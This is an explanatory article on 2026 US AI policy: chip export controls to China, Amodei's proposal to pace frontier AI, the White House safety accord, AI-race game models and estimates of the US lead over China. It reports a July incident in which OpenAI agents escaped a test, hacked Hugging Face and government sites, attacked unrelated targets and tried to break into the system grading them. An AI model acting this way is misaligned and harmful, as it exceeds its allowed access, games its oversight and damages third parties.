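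Much of what the public knows about the licences comes from records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November using a power in the export control law. Contrary to the pattern Kriner found, Republicans led inquiries into their own president's administration in both chambers, perhaps because distrust of China crosses party lines. Publishing the names and quantities gave Americans a great deal of information but told the Chinese government little it didn't know, since the buyers were Chinese.

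Even so, this oversight came late and depended on luck. Journalists found the story, and an affair brought it wide attention. Without the reporting or the affair, the records might have stayed in the committee's files, and the department might have waited longer to act on Megaspeed.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast had introduced a bill to make such scrutiny routine on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a sale to China or another country of concern would go through four steps:

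1. The chipmaker applies to the Commerce Department for a licence, as it does now.
2. If the department intends to approve, it sends two congressional committees the application, with the buyer, the quantity and the conditions. It must certify that the chips will not help the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, and that the sale will not leave American customers short or reduce America's advantage in computing power.
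3. The department waits at least 30 days.
4. Congress can block the licence in that time by enacting a joint resolution.

Congress already reviews large arms sales this way, but its power to block them is weak because a president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The notice would probably matter more than the vote, because legislators would have seen Tencent's application a month before the department approved it, early enough to object.

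Another, stronger provision of the bill would have cancelled existing licences and stopped new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chip exports. The strategy had to include the director of national intelligence's judgement on whether China would scale back its own chip industry if it could buy American chips. The case for selling the H200 depends heavily on the answer, and the administration had not published one.

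Sacks endorsed a post accusing Mast of trying to limit the president's authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic Congress could use the bill to approve sales to China, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). She was mistaken, because the bill would have let Congress block licences but not grant them. A fairer objection is that a president may want to offer chips in trade talks and cannot bargain well if every offer has to wait a month. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January and added a two-year ban on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200 (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)).

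Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, put a different version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) lists its main provisions. Negotiators changed the act again in the autumn.

| | House bill as introduced | Senate version and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chips | No licences until the strategy reaches Congress | Banned for at least 18 months |
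| H200 and weaker chips | Same freeze, then 30 days' notice for each licence | Case-by-case licences under the January rule, now written into law |
| Role of Congress | Can block a licence by joint resolution | Receives certifications about supply, military use controls and remote access |
| Renting chips abroad | A subject for the strategy | New limits on Chinese companies' remote access |

Banks's summary does not mention a power to block individual licences. Mast wrote the bill to stop sales like those of the H200, but the Senate version would give such sales a firmer legal basis. In return, Congress would take the Blackwell decision away from the president. This would make little difference to Trump for now, since he has repeatedly said China should not have those chips, but he could no longer change his mind in a negotiation. The White House has not endorsed the measure, though it supplied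 some of the language on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

By 4 December negotiators from both chambers had agreed to attach the Act to the final defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last approval came from Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland describes the Blackwell ban as lasting at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues had described the ban in an earlier draft as permanent. The final text was due within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, but Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

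The package includes two related measures. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment, and apply American controls to their companies if talks failed. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or accounting for stock. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to install its software for locating chips.

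Tracking would help with smuggling, which Huang now admits, and the remote access clause would help with chip rental. Neither would help Congress find out whether a licensed buyer such as Tencent is using its chips for the Chinese military. The Commerce Department, which approved 150,000 chips for Tencent under the January rule, would still make that judgement.

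## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI

Dario Amodei had supported chip controls partly because a longer lead over China would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. On 12 September 2026, he said democracies should start using that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the general direction. President Trump refused, citing China. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House that set no limit on the pace of development.

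### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Since roughly the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors, which made capabilities advance far faster. Amodei feared that researchers' ability to understand and control their systems might not keep up.

Amodei's other reason was OpenAI's accident in July, when a large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and hacked the start-up Hugging Face. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

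The Brazilian magazine Veja reports in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, and that other laboratories reported similar incidents. Amodei admitted to less severe incidents at Anthropic. According to a New York Times report cited in Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Developers in a democracy had created this danger, and their lead over China had not prevented it.

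Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
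3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while evaluators invited by a company have only the access it allows.

Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean halting training. He thinks the pause some researchers proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

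He also insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he again called for chip controls, better protection against model theft and action against distillation. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he acknowledged that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

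According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, and he promised to admit independent evaluators too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They also mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

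That warning applies to Anthropic, which was one of the two leaders and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage, an assurance that matters most to companies that already have one. Limiting all developers to the same pace would keep the leaders ahead of their smaller rivals. It would also delay the leaders' own products, so it would not obviously appeal to investors.

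### The White House's answer

Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States had to keep its advantage over China. On 24 September, the day he began talks with Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the president's instinct was right. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times disliked the plan for the opposite reason, seeing it as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

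Trump's argument depends on the length of the American lead, which he did not specify. If the lead is seven months, the United States would still be ahead after a three-month slowdown but might not be after a two-year one. Trump holds elected office and Amodei does not, so his refusal has democratic authority that the essay lacks. But polls had found large majorities in favour of safety even if it slowed development somewhat, and Congress had not voted on the question.

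On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways
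- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- put an independent committee of its board in charge, which receives reports from the teams and the auditors

Basu reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint a common auditor, and the companies did not agree on a single method of testing. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so voters may never hear of a warning that the board ignores.

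The accord could still help. If the Times report is right, OpenAI's staff had already warned their executives, so another internal team might not have changed anything. A warning from an outside evaluator to independent directors is harder to ignore. The first promise also directly addresses the kind of hacking that happened in July.

None of the promises slows any company down. The signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.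 The first company to abandon a voluntary slowdown gains the most from its competitors' restraint, a problem that a law would solve but the accord does not.

### A race in numbers

A leader can use its lead to improve safety only if the follower does not then overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a simple game. Each team has a capability score and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its final score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster.

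A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, the rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose an American developer leads a Chinese one by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and both sides know these numbers. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by cutting its own to just under 0.4. That win is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower races. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the follower must go below 0.2 to win. Winning is then worth less than 0.2, while losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by racing. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

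In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Precautions can also come to require a smaller sacrifice of capability. In the original game, going from no safety to full safety lowers capability by one point. If it lowers capability by only half a point, the same lead allows twice as much safety.

| Lead | Enmity | Cost of full safety | Chance of disaster |
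|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The relationships between these percentages support Amodei's claim that a lead can give a developer room for safety, although the percentages themselves are not estimates of the real danger. They also show that halving how much precautions slow the leader does as much good as doubling the lead, and that hostility can cancel the benefit of a bigger lead. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but made China mind losing more, so that enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader would still choose a safety level of 0.4.

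Knowing the rival's position can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities could each fall anywhere between 0 and 2. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether cutting corners would decide the race, so it has less reason to try. Two teams that know they are nearly level can see that a small cut would win. (When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

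This result seems to count against embedded evaluators and other ways of finding out how far a developer has got, but it comes from a game in which teams choose once and cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the best AI system gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

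If the risk of disaster is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer stable, and the leader stops at a chosen point until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be stable. A company can slow down without trusting its rival's goodwill, because the rival would also lose everything in a disaster.

In this model, the longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Embedded evaluators could reduce that temptation among American companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but no evaluators work inside Chinese laboratories for the US government. The model also assumes that both sides agree on how dangerous AI is. If one government thinks the risk is low, it has no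 reason to slow down, even if the other thinks the risk is high.

Better safety research does not always reduce the danger either. In models by Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford University, and several co-authors, developers respond to safer technology by going faster. Suppose a new technique cuts the chance that an AI model causes a disaster from 2% to 1%. If developers then release four AI models a year instead of two, the yearly risk stays at about 4%. If they release six, it rises to about 6%. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but that even very fast progress does not rule out a race. Both results support limiting speed as well as funding safety research.

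Competition with China is only part of the reason developers take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies its model to the White House accord, identifies two causes besides the contest for first place: developers care less about the distant future, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A truce with China would leave both causes in place, which is a reason for penalties at home.

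*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that players also reacted to what their opponents had just done. The game was far simpler than a contest between states, but it suggests that a wide American lead, which Anthropic expects to improve safety, might make Chinese developers more reckless while giving American ones room to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a trailing developer can also lose control of a model.

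### How far behind China is

How cautious the United States can be depends on the size of its lead over China. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese developers were about six to seven months behind, and that they would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely.

The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares the dates when American and Chinese companies release models of similar ability. On average, Chinese models have trailed by seven months. ChinaTalk thinks the true lead is about two months longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. That would make the lead about nine months, which is longer than ChinaTalk's own headline figure.

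ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, for the larger figure. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how abilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 months of that lead, using evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

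ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as "drafting", like cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. Distillation is only one way to do this. A follower can also wait until training data becomes cheap, copy methods the leader has shown to work, hire people who know those methods, or steal secrets.

| Source | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Its own assessment | At least several months |
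| Epoch AI | Release dates | About 7 months |
| IFP | Computing power, with distillation | About 6.5 months |
| IFP | Computing power, without distillation | About 13 months |
| Scott Alexander | Computing power | 12 to 24 months |

The estimates from Epoch AI and IFP agree although their methods differ, which makes the figure of six or seven months more believable. Alexander's estimate is larger partly because he converts computing power directly into time. The figures in the table are averages across many abilities, so China may be much closer in some than in others.

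Programming is probably one of them. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and that MiniMax had collected 13 million of these, mostly for programming by agents. Alibaba later collected 151 million exchanges in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Chinese companies are therefore distilling on a huge scale, but these numbers don't measure how many months it saves them.

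American companies have made distillation harder by hiding most of their models' reasoning and trying to detect suspicious use. Anthropic reports early evidence that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A programming agent's actions also remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden, and a developer can check copied code by running it.

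On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation of Chinese models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. They cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. They also consulted American frontier developers, who benefit from action against their Chinese competitors, and received classified briefings, which the public cannot check.

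The committees also say that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example is a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the American export blacklist. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. A five-month gap is little evidence that the lead has collapsed, but anyone can now download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

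Even with a steady lead of five or six months, democracies therefore have only that long before criminals everywhere get a comparable tool. The committees report that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The lead protects people only if defenders use those months to repair their systems, which requires more than developing AI quickly.

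### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits what American developers may use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. In the other, developers keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it.

Limits on computing power would shorten the American lead by less than one might expect. If an advantage of 16 to 1 is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall to 8 to 1, worth just under ten months. If Chinese developers still recovered half of that by following closely, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about five. ChinaTalk also expects this kind of slowdown to reduce the lead but not eliminate it.

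Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, but by the same arithmetic, halving their computing power would set American developers back by only about three months. To delay progress by 12 months, they would have to give up more than nine-tenths of their computing power and almost all of their lead over China. They can safely give up a few months of that lead, but a full year's delay would probably require China to slow down as well. China might slow down without an agreement, since its developers would have fewer new American models to copy, but nobody has measured how strong that effect is.

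Delaying releases would weaken the American lead even less, according to ChinaTalk's analysis. If Chinese developers gain about six months by following American models, and American companies hold each model back for another six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new material. The American lead in what laboratories have built, including unreleased models, would hold steady or even grow.

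If American companies' released models are now seven months ahead of what Chinese companies sell, a six-month delay would cut that lead to about one month until the Chinese companies began to run out of models to copy. Some customers might switch to Chinese models. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose money but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones.

A bigger problem is that delaying releases, as the testing Amodei proposed in June would, does little about dangers that arise before release. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased model. Longer testing would mainly help prevent misuse by customers. To prevent another such hack, evaluators would have to monitor how companies use their models before release, as Amodei's first step would allow.

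### What could go wrong

All of these calculations depend on estimates that could be wrong by several months. IFP had little evidence on distillation, and ChinaTalk says that other estimates of its value vary considerably. The link between computing power and ability is based on past models and may not hold now that AI does more of the research. If each month of American work now produces much more progress, a month's delay also gives up more progress. But a faster leader would be harder for China to catch, so the change could help either side.

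Supporters of racing might also argue that a slowdown would make theft more damaging. If Chinese spies stole the files of the best American model, the American lead would disappear immediately, and the stolen model would stay near the frontier for twice as long if the leader were moving at half speed. But racing does not protect the files, and Amodei asks for better security alongside the slowdown.

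Chinese laboratories tend to release models quickly, according to ChinaTalk, which suggests that their best models are not far ahead of the ones they have released. But the House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If it did, American analysts would lose their main way of measuring the gap between American and Chinese models, and rumour could take its place, as it did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Rumours of a secret Chinese model could end an American slowdown even if the model did not exist.

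The most serious difficulty is verification. Nobody has shown how the United States could confirm that a Chinese laboratory had slowed down, and Chinese officials could not easily inspect American ones. This rules out a treaty that depends on trust, but not a limited American slowdown, which would need no Chinese promise. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate by itself without losing its lead. Congress could make this safer by letting the government relax the limits if independent analysts found that the lead had fallen below a set number of months. The analysts would have to explain their estimate as publicly as possible, so that neither the companies nor the president could simply announce that China was catching up.

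### Talks with Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials.

The 2026 talks have gone further. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that both sides also promised to improve communication between their militaries in a crisis.

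On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying there should be "no illusions" about their differences. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

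Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Xi also called for coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither account mentions a way to check compliance. At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Veja reports.

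These results are modest, but they are evidence against the claims that chip controls rule out talks and that the easier agreements must wait for a longer American lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Beijing objected, but the leaders still met. The two governments also agreed on an incident channel when the American lead was probably well below the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted.

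If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, a quick explanation through an incident channel could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel would not slow either country's developers or let one government inspect the other's laboratories. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could use that meeting to decide which incidents require an alert, starting with whether the one at Hugging Face would have required one.
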